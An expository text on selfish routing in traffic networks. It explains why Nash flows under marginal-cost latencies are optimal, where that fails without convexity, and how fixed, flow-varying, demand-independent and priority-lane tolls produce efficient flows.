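The total latency is x(x + 1) + 2(1 − x)² = 3(x − ½)² + 5/4, which confirms the second row. Unlike in Pigou's network, both links carry traffic in both flows, and the planner moves a sixth of the traffic from the second link to the first. With latencies in hours, travel time rises from 80 minutes to 90 on the first link and falls from 80 to 60 on the second, and the average falls to 75.

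In the Braess network with its middle edge, the optimal flow sends half of the traffic along each of the two outer routes and none across the middle. The edges with latency x each carry ½, so their marginal cost is 2 · ½ = 1. The constant edges also have a marginal cost of 1, and the middle edge has a marginal cost of 0. Each outer route then has marginal cost 1 + 1 = 2, and the middle route has 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, so nobody gains by taking the middle edge in the modified game, although anyone would under the original latencies.

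Adding a road cannot raise the total latency C of a Nash flow for the marginal-cost latencies. Such a flow minimizes C, and the minimum cannot rise because the planner could leave the new road empty.

### When selfish routing is already optimal

If every latency has the form a_e · x^p with the same exponent p, then

ℓ*_e(x) = (p + 1) · a_e · x^p = (p + 1) · ℓ_e(x).

Replacing ℓ with ℓ* multiplies the latency of every path by p + 1, so the fastest paths remain the fastest, and the Nash flows and the optimal flows are the same. This holds in any network and for any traffic rates. For p = 1, Roughgarden and Tardos trace the result to Dafermos and Sparrow, and note that others had studied this case in connection with electrical networks.

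The exponents must agree. In Pigou's example they are 0 and 1, so ℓ* multiplies the latency of the wide link by 1 and that of the narrow link by 2, which changes how travellers rank the links. A constant term can also change the ranking, as on the link with latency x + 1.

Constants do no harm if they add up to the same amount on every path of a commodity. With affine latencies, let B_P be the sum of the constants b_e along path P. Then

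ℓ*_P(f) = 2 · ℓ_P(f) − B_P,

and if B_P is the same for all the commodity's paths, ℓ and ℓ* rank them alike. In the Braess network without the middle edge, each route contains one constant edge of latency 1, so the Nash flow is optimal. The middle edge opens a route with no constant at all, and the two rankings part.

### One method for both flows

Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten did not propose a way to compute either flow, because they judged it impractical with the computers of the time. Their equilibrium model let the amount of travel vary with its cost. They also discussed fixed rates, but did not formulate the equilibrium for them mathematically. In 1969, Dafermos and Sparrow treated fixed rates, gave algorithms for both the user-optimized and the system-optimizing flow on networks of any shape, and proved that the algorithms converge. J. A. Tomlin had done so for linear costs three years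 earlier.

The theorem makes a second algorithm unnecessary. Any method that finds Nash flows will find optimal flows if its input is ℓ* instead of ℓ. The Frank–Wolfe method, which Correa and Stier-Moses describe as the basis of most commercial traffic software, is an example. Each round starts from a current flow and has three steps:

1. Compute each edge's latency at the current flow and hold it fixed.
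2. Find the fastest path for each commodity at these latencies, and the flow y that sends all traffic along these paths.
3. Move the current flow towards y, stopping where the potential is smallest.

The method finds an optimal flow when its first two steps use marginal costs and its third uses total latency. For the links with latencies x + 1 and 2x, the marginal costs at the Nash flow are 5/3 and 8/3, so y puts everyone on the first link. Between the Nash flow and y, total latency is smallest at the even split, which is optimal, so one round is enough. Larger networks take many rounds, and the method tends to zigzag as it gets close to the solution.

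The convexity inequality also gives a stopping rule. No flow is cheaper than y at the frozen marginal costs, so the current flow f exceeds the optimum by at most

Σ_e ℓ*_e(f_e) · (f_e − y_e).

At the Nash flow in the example, this bound is 7/3 − 5/3 = 2/3, while the true excess is only 1/12. But the bound shrinks to zero as the flow approaches the optimum, and it can be computed without knowing the optimum.

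*Security-Induced Braess Paradoxes in Service Function Chain Orchestration* (2026) uses the substitution to find out why adding a security gateway to a data network can slow its traffic. If delays rise at equilibrium but not at the optimum, the gateway slows traffic only because of how the traffic uses it. The delays are affine, so the paper doubles the slope of each one, solves for the equilibrium, and measures the resulting flow with the original delays. The last step is needed because the modified delays overstate travel time. In the example with latencies x + 1 and 2x, each traveller faces a cost of 2 in the modified game, but the average journey takes 5/4.

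## What does the theorem assume, and what fails without it?

The proofs assume that every latency function is differentiable, that the total latency x · ℓ(x) on each edge is convex, and that an edge's delay depends only on its own traffic. The two directions of the theorem do not both need all three assumptions.

If the latencies are differentiable, an optimal flow is a Nash flow for ℓ* whether or not x · ℓ(x) is convex. The converse needs convexity. Without it, a flow can be a Nash flow for ℓ* because no small shift of traffic looks worthwhile, even though a large shift would reduce total travel time.

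### Which latency functions are standard

If ℓ has two derivatives, the second derivative of x · ℓ(x) is

2ℓ'(x) + x · ℓ''(x),

and ℓ is standard when this is never negative. Latency never falls as traffic grows, so ℓ' is at least zero, and every convex latency function is therefore standard. A function that bends downwards can also be standard if it does not bend too sharply. Roughgarden gives the example log(1 + x), for which the expression is 2/(1 + x) − x/(1 + x)² = (2 + x)/(1 + x)², which is always positive.

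Multiplying the expression by x gives the derivative of x² · ℓ'(x). A latency function is therefore standard exactly when x² · ℓ'(x) never decreases, which means that its slope may shrink as traffic grows, but no faster than 1/x². The function 1 − 1/(4x), from the earlier example with several optimal flows, is exactly at this limit because its slope is 1/(4x²). Its total latency, x − ¼, is a straight line.

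A standard latency function therefore can never become completely flat once it has begun to rise. Smoothed step functions, Roughgarden's main example of nonstandard latencies, stay low, climb over a short range of traffic and then level off.

### A bridge with a ceiling on its delay

Suppose one unit of traffic can take a bypass, which always takes 1.25 hours, or a bridge. With traffic x, the bridge takes 3x² − 2x³ hours up to x = 1 and one hour beyond that. This is a smooth S-shaped curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and is flat at both ends. The marginal cost of the bridge up to x = 1 is

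ℓ*(x) = 9x² − 8x³,

which rises to about 1.69 at x = ¾ and then falls to 1 at x = 1. A nearly full bridge has a low marginal cost because its latency has almost stopped rising, so another driver hardly delays anyone.

With x on the bridge, the total latency is 3x³ − 2x⁴ + 1.25(1 − x). Three flows are Nash flows for the marginal-cost latencies:

| Traffic on the bridge | Marginal cost of the bridge | Marginal cost of the bypass | Total latency |
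|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.875 |
| about 0.953 | 1.25 | 1.25 | about 1.006 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |

The even split is optimal. The marginal costs are equal again when 0.953 of the traffic is on the bridge, but total latency has a local maximum there. When everyone is on the bridge, nobody in the modified game wants to leave, because the bypass has the higher marginal cost. Moving a few drivers to the bypass would raise the total latency, but moving half of all drivers would cut it by an eighth.

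A Nash flow for ℓ* can likewise fail to minimize total travel time with any latency function whose marginal cost ℓ* falls somewhere. Suppose ℓ* is continuous and is lower at b than at some smaller amount a. Put an edge with this latency function in parallel with a link of constant latency k, where k lies between ℓ*(b) and ℓ*(a), and send b units of traffic. Let z be the last point between a and b where ℓ* equals k. Sending z units over the edge and the rest over the constant link is a Nash flow for ℓ*. But the edge's marginal cost is below k between z and b, so moving all the traffic onto the edge lowers total travel time. Therefore no condition weaker than convexity can guarantee the theorem in every network.

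Correa and Stier-Moses note that when latencies can fall as traffic rises, as ℓ* does here, flows that minimise the potential are still equilibria, but the potential may have several local minima. The Frank–Wolfe method can stop at one that is not the global minimum. If it starts with everyone on the bridge, the bridge has the lower marginal cost, so the method makes no change. The error bound used in its stopping rule is then zero, but the true error is 0.125.

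Traffic would also start at the bad equilibrium. Under the ordinary latencies everyone takes the bridge, because it never takes more than an hour. If a planner then charged each driver the externality term x · ℓ'(x) at the current traffic, the charge on the bridge would be zero, so nobody would switch routes.

A fixed toll of 0.75, which is the externality term at the even split, works better. The bridge's latency plus toll is then ℓ(x) + 0.75, which rises steadily from 0.75 to 1.75 and equals the bypass's 1.25 only at x = ½. Adding a constant to an increasing function leaves it increasing, but adding x · ℓ'(x) may not. *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2005) gives the general result that, with fixed charges and nondecreasing latencies, each edge has the same latency in every Nash flow. But the planner must already know the optimal flow to set this toll.

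When a charge varies with traffic, the equilibrium it leads to depends on how travellers adjust. *Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation* (Sandholm, 2004) studies such charges for large populations that gradually switch to better options. Under a wide range of adjustment rules, the total payoff, counting externalities but not the charges, rises until the population reaches an equilibrium. If the total payoff is concave, which for fixed traffic means that total latency is convex, the population ends at an efficient state from any starting point. In the bridge example, it would end at the even split only if less than about 95.3 per cent of the traffic started on the bridge.

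Occasional mistakes can move travellers out of a bad equilibrium. *Pigouvian Pricing and Stochastic Evolutionary Implementation* (Sandholm, 2005) models finitely many players who reconsider one at a time and sometimes choose a worse option, with worse options less likely to be chosen. When mistakes are rare enough, the players spend nearly all of the long run in efficient states, even if the charges create several equilibria. A large population may take a very long time to reach an efficient state, since nearly 5 per cent of the drivers on the bridge would have to take the bypass by mistake before others had a reason to follow.

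### Latencies with kinks

A latency function with a corner has no single slope there, but it has one slope to the left and another to the right. If x · ℓ(x) is convex, both exist everywhere, and Roughgarden and Tardos restate the condition for an optimal flow in terms of them. Let c⁻_P(f) be the sum of the left derivatives of x · ℓ(x) along path P, and c⁺_Q(f) the sum of the right derivatives along path Q. A flow is optimal if and only if

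c⁻_P(f) ≤ c⁺_Q(f)

for any two paths of a commodity with f_P > 0. The left side is the saving per unit from taking a little traffic off P, and the right side is the cost per unit of adding it to Q.

Suppose one unit of traffic divides between two roads. A narrow road takes x hours when it carries x units of traffic, up to x = ½, and 3x − 1 hours beyond that. A wide road always takes 1.5 hours. At x = ½, the narrow road's total latency has a left derivative of 2 · ½ = 1 and a right derivative of 6 · ½ − 1 = 2. Moving a little traffic to the wide road therefore saves 1 hour per unit on the narrow road and adds 1.5 on the wide one, while moving traffic the other way adds 2 and saves 1.5. The even split is therefore optimal, with a total latency of 1.

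Any number between 1 and 2 can serve as the marginal cost at the corner, and the optimal flow is a Nash flow if we choose 1.5. The fixed toll on the narrow road must then be 1.5 − ½ = 1. Setting the toll to either one-sided externality term gives the wrong flow, since a toll of ½ puts two thirds of the traffic on the narrow road and a toll of 3/2 empties it. The narrow road's latency function determines only that the right toll lies between these values, so the planner also needs the other road's latency to find it.

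A corner where the slope of the latency falls makes x · ℓ(x) nonconvex, which causes the same problem as with the bridge. One latency with such a corner is the smaller of x and 1, which rises steadily and then stays constant.

### Delays caused by traffic on other edges

On a two-way street, heavy traffic in one direction can slow the other, and at a junction the cars on one road delay those that must give way. The latency of an edge is then a function ℓ_e(f) of the traffic on several edges, and one more traveller on e can delay people who never use e. The marginal cost must count all of them:

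ℓ*_e(f) = ℓ_e(f) + Σ_e' f_e' · ∂ℓ_e'/∂f_e.

The sum runs over every edge e' in the network, including e itself. The derivative ∂ℓ_e'/∂f_e is the rate at which the latency of e' rises with traffic on e, and f_e' is the number of people it delays. If each edge's latency depends only on its own traffic, only the term f_e · ℓ'_e(f_e) remains.

Suppose one unit of traffic chooses between a main road and a side road that must give way to it where they meet. With x on the main road and y on the side road, the main road takes 1 + x hours and the side road takes 2y + ½x. In the Nash flow 0.4 of the traffic takes the main road, and every journey takes 1.4 hours. The marginal costs are

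- 1 + 2x + ½y on the main road, where ½y is the delay to drivers waiting on the side road;
- 4y + ½x on the side road.

The two roads' marginal costs are equal at the even split, where both are 2.25 and the total latency is 1.375. A planner who ignored the effect of one road's traffic on the other road's latency would leave out the ½y term and put 6/11 of the traffic on the main road, raising the total latency to about 1.380.

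An optimal flow is still a Nash flow for these latencies, by the same argument about small shifts of traffic. Smith (1979), in *The marginal cost taxation of a transportation network*, allowed such interactions and showed that marginal-cost taxes are optimal "in the usual local sense". For the converse, the total latency must be convex as a function of all the edge flows together, so checking each edge separately is no longer enough.

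Suppose one unit of cars and one unit of lorries travel on two roads. A car's travel time on either road, in hours, equals the number of units of lorries on it, and a lorry's equals the number of units of cars. The south road adds half an hour for cars. If the cars go north and the lorries south, total latency is zero. If the cars go south and the lorries north, it is ½, yet this arrangement is also a Nash flow for the marginal-cost latencies. A car that moved north would have a marginal cost of 2, one hour for itself and one for the lorries it delayed, and a lorry that moved south would also have a marginal cost of 2. Vehicles are charged nothing in either arrangement because cars and lorries never use the same road.

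A rule that kept lorries off the north road would solve the problem. Netter (1972), in *Allocation of Traffic, and Changes Based on Social Marginal Costs*, similarly argued that when there are several types of traffic, equilibrium is not unique, tolls equal to the marginal social cost do not in general minimise total cost, and regulations should supplement the tolls.

### When a potential exists

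The slope of the potential Φ with respect to the traffic on each edge is that edge's latency. If such a function exists when latencies interact, then

∂ℓ_e/∂f_e' = ∂ℓ_e'/∂f_e

for every pair of edges, because both sides are the same second derivative of Φ and the order of differentiation does not matter. This is the symmetry condition: a little more traffic on one edge must slow the other edge as much as the reverse.

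Opposing lanes of one street may satisfy the symmetry condition. If they take x + ½y and y + ½x hours, the potential is ½x² + ½y² + ½xy, whose slopes in x and y are the two latencies. According to Boyce and colleagues, Dafermos showed in 1971 and 1972 that equilibria still solve a minimisation problem under this condition. The example with cars and lorries also satisfies it, so symmetry does not guarantee convexity.

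The junction with the side road does not satisfy this condition, since traffic on the main road delays the side road but not the reverse. Suppose we fill the roads gradually and add up the latency that each bit of traffic meets. For the even split, filling the main road first gives 5/8 + 3/8 = 1. Filling the side road first gives 1/4 + 5/8 = 7/8, because the drivers on it then meet no cross traffic. The sum depends on the order of arrival, so it is not a function of the flow. With two roads and a fixed rate, the flow can vary in only one direction, and some other function will still have the equilibrium as its minimum. This workaround is not available in general for larger networks.

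The modified game always has a potential, even when the original game has none. The latencies ℓ*_e(f) are by definition the partial derivatives of the total latency C, so their cross-derivatives are symmetric and C is the potential. Sandholm (2004) applies this to commuters who choose when to drive as well as where. Without charges, that game has no potential because early and late drivers do not delay each other equally, but charging each driver for the delay he currently causes creates one.

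### Equilibrium without a potential

The frozen-cost inequality from the first proof remains valid for any kind of interaction. A flow f is a Nash flow exactly when

Σ_e ℓ_e(f) · f_e ≤ Σ_e ℓ_e(f) · g_e for every flow g.

It did not matter in the derivation which traffic had produced the frozen latencies, so the inequality requires neither symmetry nor a potential.

The variational inequality can also be used to prove that an equilibrium exists. The proof subtracts each edge's current latency from its flow, then moves to the nearest edge flows that carry the required traffic. If the latencies are continuous, this is a continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some flow unchanged, and that flow satisfies the inequality. *Traffic Equilibrium and Variational Inequalities* (Dafermos, 1980) uses the theory of such inequalities to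 prove existence for interacting links, design an algorithm and estimate how fast it converges. *The existence, uniqueness and stability of traffic equilibria* (Smith, 1979) gives conditions for all three properties when junction delays depend on the crossing traffic.

Uniqueness requires a replacement for the assumption that each latency rises with its own traffic. The usual one is monotonicity, which requires that

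Σ_e (ℓ_e(f) − ℓ_e(g)) · (f_e − g_e) ≥ 0

for any two flows f and g. If both are Nash flows, adding their two inequalities shows that this sum is at most zero. When the sum is strictly positive for any two different sets of edge flows, there can be only one equilibrium set of edge flows. The junction passes this test. If the traffic on its roads differs by u and v between two flows, the sum is u² + ½uv + 2v², which is positive unless u and v are both zero. For the cars and lorries the corresponding sum can be negative. Under the weaker condition, Smith (1982), in *Junction interactions and monotonicity in traffic assignment*, proved that the set of equilibria is convex if monotonicity and continuity hold at each junction, so any mixture of two equilibria is also an equilibrium.

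Boyce and colleagues note that these inequalities are usually solved as a series of minimisation problems. For the junction, we can hold the delay from cross traffic fixed, solve the ordinary routing game, update the delay and repeat. If we start with no cross traffic, the share on the main road is 0.333 after one round, 0.389 after two and 0.398 after three, and it approaches the equilibrium value of 0.4.

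## Does charging the marginal cost as a toll produce the optimal flow?

A planner can charge a toll on each road equal to the difference between its marginal cost and its travel time. Suppose that everyone values an hour equally, so that we can express tolls in hours, and that each traveller picks the path with the smallest sum of time and toll. On an edge with traffic x, a toll of x · ℓ'(x) raises the cost of crossing from ℓ(x) to ℓ(x) + x · ℓ'(x), which is ℓ*(x). Travellers who pay this toll are therefore playing the modified game, whose equilibria are the optimal flows of the original network.

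Total latency counts the time travellers spend but not the tolls they pay. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2003), in *Pricing Networks with Selfish Routing*, note that leaving out the tolls makes sense only if the revenue returns to travellers in some form, such as an equal refund to everyone.

### Fixed and flow-varying tolls

A planner can charge x · ℓ'_e(x) at whatever traffic x an edge currently carries, which is a flow-varying toll. Or he can work out the optimal flow f* in advance and charge the constant f*_e · ℓ'_e(f*_e), which is a fixed toll. If the latencies are differentiable, the two tolls offer different guarantees:

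| | Flow-varying toll | Fixed toll |
|---|---|---|
| The planner must know | each edge's latency function and current traffic | the optimal flow, and the slope of each latency there |
| The optimal flow is an equilibrium | always | always |
| Every equilibrium is optimal | if x · ℓ(x) is convex on every edge | always |
| The toll still works after demand or the network changes | yes, under the same condition | not in general |

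Brown and Marden, in *The Robustness of Marginal-Cost Taxes in Affine Congestion Games*, call the flow-varying toll "network-agnostic" because the charge on each edge depends only on that edge. The planner does not have to forecast demand or change the formula when a new road opens. Without convexity, some equilibria may not minimize total travel time, as in the example of the bridge whose delay is capped.

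The fixed toll makes the cost of edge e equal to ℓ_e(x) + f*_e · ℓ'_e(f*_e). At x = f*_e this is the marginal cost, so every path costs the same under f* as it does in the modified game, and f* is an equilibrium. Every other equilibrium under the same tolls has the same total latency. Let g be another equilibrium. Under fixed tolls, each edge has the same latency in g as in f*. Where g_e differs from f*_e, the latency is constant between the two amounts, so its slope at f*_e is zero and the toll is zero. Total tolls are therefore the same under both flows. The sum of total latency and total tolls is also the same, so the total latencies are equal.

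This argument holds only for the demand and the network that the planner used to compute f*. Suppose one unit of traffic uses Pigou's two roads, with a fixed toll of ½ on the narrow one, and roadworks slow the wide road from 1 hour to 1½. The optimal flow now puts ¾ of the traffic on the narrow road, for a total latency of 15/16. But latency plus toll on the narrow road is at most 1 + ½, even when it carries all the traffic, so everyone takes it and the total latency is 1, the same as without a toll. A toll equal to x, the amount of traffic on the narrow road, would produce the optimal split, since 2x = 1½ at x = ¾.

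### Pigou's roads with uncertain demand

Errors in forecasting demand have a similar effect. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klimm and Scarsini, 2017) considers Pigou's roads with an arbitrary amount μ of traffic. The optimal flow puts min(μ, ½) on the narrow link, so the fixed marginal-cost toll there is also min(μ, ½), and the wide link has no toll.

A planner who expects a demand of ¼ sets a toll of ¼. If the demand turns out to be 1, travellers take the narrow link until x + ¼ = 1, so ¾ of them use it. Total latency is 9/16 + 1/4 = 0.8125, compared with 0.75 at the optimum and 1 without a toll. A toll half the correct size of ½ therefore achieves three quarters of the possible saving.

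A constant toll of ½ is optimal at every demand μ. If μ is below ½, the narrow link costs less than 1 even with the toll, so everyone takes it, which is optimal. If μ is above ½, the narrow link's cost reaches 1 when it carries ½, and the rest of the traffic takes the wide link. A flow-varying toll produces the same flows but can charge less. At a demand of ¼, it charges each traveller ¼ of an hour, while the constant toll charges ½.

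A wrong forecast can also make a toll harmful. In the Braess network with its free middle edge, suppose the planner expects 2 units of traffic. The optimal flow sends one unit along each outer route, so the marginal-cost toll is 1 on each of the two congestible edges. If the demand is only ½, the middle route has two tolls, and the traffic splits between the outer routes, where every trip takes 1¼ hours. Without tolls, everyone would take the middle route and the trip would take 1 hour, which is optimal. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues give this example with an expected demand of 1, but the marginal-cost tolls would then be ½, and tolls of ½ on those two edges are optimal at every demand.

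### When one toll suits every demand

Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues prove that such demand-independent tolls exist in any network where every latency has the form

ℓ_e(x) = t_e + a_e · x^β

with the same exponent β on all edges. This includes all affine latencies and the road-planning formula. The marginal cost can then be written as

ℓ*_e(x) = t_e + (β + 1) · a_e · x^β = (β + 1) · (ℓ_e(x) − (β/(β + 1)) · t_e).

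If the planner pays each traveller a subsidy of (β/(β + 1)) · t_e for crossing edge e, the cost of the edge becomes ℓ*_e(x)/(β + 1). These costs rank paths in the same order as ℓ*, so the equilibrium is optimal at any demand. In Pigou's network the subsidy is ½ on the wide link. A toll of ½ on the narrow link has the same effect, because travellers who must make the trip respond only to the difference in cost between the links.

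Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues show that for any increasing latency function ℓ outside this family with x · ℓ(x) strictly convex, there are two parallel links, with latencies that differ only by a constant, for which no fixed toll is optimal at every demand. A fixed toll can also fail when the two links have different exponents. Suppose the latencies are x and ½ + x². The optimal flow begins to use the second link when the first carries ¼, where both marginal costs are ½. The toll on the first link must then equal the difference in latency, ½ − ¼ = ¼. At a demand of 9/8, the optimal flow puts 5/8 on the first link and ½ on the second. Their latencies are 5/8 and 3/4, so the toll must fall to 1/8.

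A planner may also be unwilling to pay subsidies, which he can avoid if the network has no directed cycles. In a network with a crossing road that runs both ways, the optimal flow may use one direction when traffic is light and the opposite one when it is heavy. In one such example, the tolls on the two directions must add up to −1.5, so at least one is a subsidy. With a single origin and destination, the planner can still choose tolls that never cost him money overall.

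Real road networks have many two-way streets and many origins, so Paul, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing*, look for a practical correction instead. They assume that the planner cannot revise tolls often and may not observe how demand has shifted. They keep the marginal-cost tolls for a base demand and add a permanent charge on bottlenecks, which they identify from the map alone as roads whose ends join many other roads but offer few short detours. In simulations on eight real networks, the extra charge brought bottleneck traffic up to 29 per cent closer to the optimum when demand shifted, but it changed the worst-case total travel time by less than 0.25 per cent. Little time could be saved, because total travel time at equilibrium without tolls was at most 9.4 per cent above the optimum at the base demand and at most 20 per cent above it at the shifted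 demands.

### Many tolls produce the same flow

Once we know an optimal flow f*, the latencies ℓ_e(f*_e) are fixed numbers. Tolls τ_e make f* an equilibrium exactly when every path that carries traffic has the smallest sum of latency and tolls for its commodity. These conditions are linear in the tolls. A large network has too many paths to list, but we can state the same conditions edge by edge. For each commodity i, give every node v a number π_v, the least cost of reaching v from the source. Then, for each edge e from v to w,

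π_w ≤ π_v + ℓ_e(f*_e) + τ_e,

with equality if commodity i uses the edge. Following a path from source to destination and adding up these inequalities shows that no path is cheaper than the ones in use. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues credit this kind of description to several groups working in the late 1990s.

Because the conditions are linear, a planner can use linear programming to choose, among the tolls that produce the optimal flow, those that best serve another aim. Cole and colleagues mention minimising what travellers pay as one such aim. In the Braess network with one unit of traffic, marginal-cost tolls charge every traveller the money value of half an hour. A single toll of ½ on the middle edge also produces the optimal flow, since the middle route's travel time plus toll is then ½ + ½ + ½ = 3/2, the same as the travel time on each outer route. Nobody takes the middle edge in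 that equilibrium, so nobody pays.

If the planner can charge on only some of the roads, tolls may not be able to produce the optimal flow, and finding the best tolls is much harder. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues report a result by Martin Hoefer, Lars Olbrich and Alexander Skopalik (2008) that this problem is NP-hard in general networks, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist.

Sandholm (2002), in *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing*, describes a family of flow-varying tolls that all lead to the optimum. For any number η greater than −1, he charges

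(x · ℓ'(x) − η · ℓ(x)) / (1 + η)

on each edge. Adding the latency gives ℓ*(x)/(1 + η), so the ranking of paths is the same as under marginal costs. Setting η = 0 gives the marginal-cost toll. For larger η, the planner charges on edges whose elasticity x · ℓ'(x)/ℓ(x) exceeds η and pays a subsidy on the others. With one unit of traffic on Pigou's roads, η = ⅓ leads to a charge of ¼ on the narrow link and a subsidy of ¼ on the wide one. Half of the traffic takes each link, so the budget balances. With η = 1 there is no charge, only a subsidy of ½ on the wide link. When all latencies share the exponent β, setting η = β gives the demand-independent subsidies. If demand is fixed, the planner can raise any revenue above −C(f*), the amount that would repay travellers for all the time they spend.

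### Finding tolls without knowing the latencies

Both kinds of marginal-cost toll require the planner to know how steeply each latency rises. *Achieving Target Equilibria in Network Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions* (Bhaskar, Ligett and colleagues, 2014) shows how a planner can find suitable tolls without this knowledge. The planner knows the network, the demand and a target flow, and repeatedly sets tolls, observes the resulting equilibrium and tries again. The number of trials grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The final tolls produce the target flow exactly if the latencies are linear, and approximately for more general latencies such as convex polynomials.

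In each trial, the planner guesses a set of latency functions, together with tolls that would make the target flow an equilibrium under them, and imposes the tolls. If a different flow g appears, the guess was wrong, because a game with strictly increasing latencies cannot have two equilibria with different edge flows. Since g is an equilibrium under the true latencies, they satisfy a linear inequality that the guessed ones violate. The planner discards every candidate that violates this inequality and picks the next guess from near the middle of the remaining set.

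The toll-setter may never learn the latencies themselves. On a network with a single road, all the traffic takes it whatever the toll, so the road's latency can't be inferred from the equilibrium flow. The method can also handle limits on the tolls, such as a ban on charging at certain roads or a cap on what one traveller pays. But even for parallel links with linear latencies, the number of trials must grow at least in proportion to the number of links.

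The planner still needs a target flow, and he cannot compute the optimal one without knowing the latencies. Roth, Ullman and Wu (2015), in *Watch and Learn*, remove this requirement by letting him observe total latency after each trial. Their method requires the latencies to be convex and strictly increasing, but the planner needs no formula for them. Total latency is then a convex function of the edge flows, but not in general of the tolls, so a direct search over tolls could get stuck. They therefore run one search inside another. The inner search adjusts the tolls until traffic comes close to a chosen target, and the outer one compares total latencies and moves the target. In both methods the planner observes only equilibria, so in a city each trial would last as long as drivers take to settle down.

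### Do travellers reach the tolled equilibrium?

Sandholm (2002) assumes that, as travellers gradually switch routes, traffic on the whole moves towards cheaper ones and stops moving only at an equilibrium. Let v_P be the rate at which traffic on path P grows. The potential of the tolled game then changes at the rate

Σ_P v_P · (ℓ_P(f) + τ_P),

where τ_P is the total toll on P. The amount of traffic in each commodity is fixed, so its rates v_P add up to zero, and the sum is negative whenever traffic moves from costlier paths to cheaper ones. With flow-varying tolls at marginal cost, this potential is C, which is why such tolls lead traffic to the optimal flow from any starting point when total latency is convex.

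Traffic also converges to the optimal flow under fixed tolls, and Sandholm's proof assumes only that latencies are increasing. He therefore suggests that a planner who does not know the demand start with flow-varying tolls, wait for traffic to settle, and then fix each toll at its current level. After a temporary disturbance, the fixed tolls bring traffic back to the same flow.

He cites Singapore as evidence that such charging is practical. In 1975 the city began charging drivers to enter its centre at peak times, with stickers that police checked at the roadside. In 1998 it switched to electronic gantries, which can charge for particular stretches of road and vary the charge with congestion.

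Travellers who only copy one another are an exception, because they never try a route that nobody is using. Sandholm shows that they too converge if every route has some traffic at the start.

His travellers respond to current delays on every route, even those they have not tried. *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (Fudenberg and He, 2026) studies travellers who learn a road's average delay only by driving on it. After a few unlucky trips, an impatient traveller may permanently abandon a good road, since trying it again would take extra time today. As travellers become more patient and make more trips, the long-run flow approaches a Nash flow. If average delays are affine and the planner charges fixed marginal-cost tolls, total travel time approaches the minimum. The result depends on people's initial beliefs. Fudenberg and He construct a three-player game in which some initial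 beliefs keep even very patient players away from equilibrium.

### Travellers who can stay at home

So far every trip has to take place. Suppose instead that people can choose whether to travel on a single road with latency x. One unit of people could use it, and the values of their trips are spread evenly between 0 and 1 hour. If x of them travel, they are the ones who value the trip most, and the traveler who values it least values it at 1 − x.

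Without a toll, people travel as long as the trip is worth more than the time it takes, so 1 − x = x and half of them go. Their trips have a total value of 3/8 and take a total time of ¼, so the net benefit is 1/8. A planner would set the value of the last trip equal to its marginal cost, 2x, so that only a third of the people go. The net benefit is then 5/18 − 1/9 = 1/6. A flow-varying toll of x achieves this and equals a third of an hour at equilibrium.

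Sandholm (2002) proves the general result. Under marginal-cost tolls, a person travels if the trip is worth at least ℓ*_P on the cheapest path, which is exactly when a planner would want them to. The planner does not need to know how anyone values a trip, but tolls that give the same routes are no longer interchangeable. On Pigou's roads, a subsidy of ½ on the wide link divides a fixed amount of traffic the same way as a toll of ½ on the narrow one, but when people can stay at home, the subsidy draws too many onto the roads. A planner who also wants to reduce pollution can count each hour of travel k times, with k above 1, and set tolls that raise every path's cost to k times its marginal cost.

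A planner could instead ask people what their trips are worth and assign routes accordingly. Under the standard scheme, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, each person pays for the loss their presence causes others. Sandholm (2004) finds that people pay the same amounts as under the tolls. With tolls, however, the planner does not have to collect reports or check that drivers follow assigned routes.

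*Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (Su, Mehr and Sastry, 2026) extends the model to people who value several destinations differently and can also stay at home. It also allows hard limits on how much traffic a road can take. If x · ℓ(x) is convex on every road, the marginal-cost toll still leads to the best outcome, provided the planner adds a further charge on roads that have reached their limit.

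### Paying for priority

Compulsory tolls are often unpopular. *Selfish routing games with priority lanes* (Li, Skopalik and Uetz, 2026) shows that a voluntary charge can also produce the optimal flow when latencies are affine. On every edge, travellers choose between a free regular service and a paid service that lets them go first.

The paper treats travellers as crossing one after another. A traveller with z others ahead takes time az + b, so the average latency at traffic x is ℓ(x) = ½ax + b. If v travellers pay for priority and r do not, the payers take ½av + b on average and the others take av + ½ar + b. The priority fee is the fixed marginal-cost toll, f*_e · ℓ'_e(f*_e) = ½a · f*_e.

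Suppose everyone on the edge pays at the optimal flow. Each traveller then spends ½a · f*_e + b in time and ½a · f*_e in fees, for a total of a · f*_e + b, the marginal cost. A traveller who refused to pay would wait for everyone else and spend the same total, a · f*_e + b, entirely in time. Nobody gains by refusing, and each traveller's total on every edge equals the marginal cost, so the optimal flow is an equilibrium. Li and colleagues prove that every other equilibrium has the same total latency.

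On Pigou's narrow link the fee is ½, and at equilibrium everyone on the link pays it, so nobody overtakes anybody. Travellers pay only because they would otherwise go last. Paying is optional, but in this example the scheme collects the same money from the same people as a toll would. A high enough toll can empty a road, but this scheme can't, because travellers can always use the road for free. The fee is fixed, so the planner must still know the optimal flow to set it.

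He must also be able to set a different fee on each edge. Li and colleagues construct networks where k + 1 units of traffic choose between a road that always takes 1 hour and k + 1 congestible routes, each with total latency x. The congestible routes have one edge, two edges, four edges, and so on. In the optimal flow each of these routes carries ½ and needs fees of ½ in total, so the right fee per edge halves from one route to the next. A single fee for all edges can be about right for only one or two routes. On routes with far fewer edges, the fees add up to too little to matter. On routes with far more edges, the fee is so high compared with the delay on each edge that nobody buys priority. As k grows, the ratio of equilibrium latency to the optimum approaches 4/3, the same as in Pigou's network without any charge. Offering priority on only some of the edges does not help.

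## How does the equivalence prove that selfish routing costs at most 4/3 of the optimum when latencies are affine?

Marginal costs are also useful when drivers aren't charged for them. Roughgarden and Tardos used them to prove that when every latency is affine, the total latency of a Nash flow is at most 4/3 of the minimum. This holds for any network, number of commodities and traffic rates. Pigou's network has exactly this ratio, so the price of anarchy for affine latencies is 4/3.

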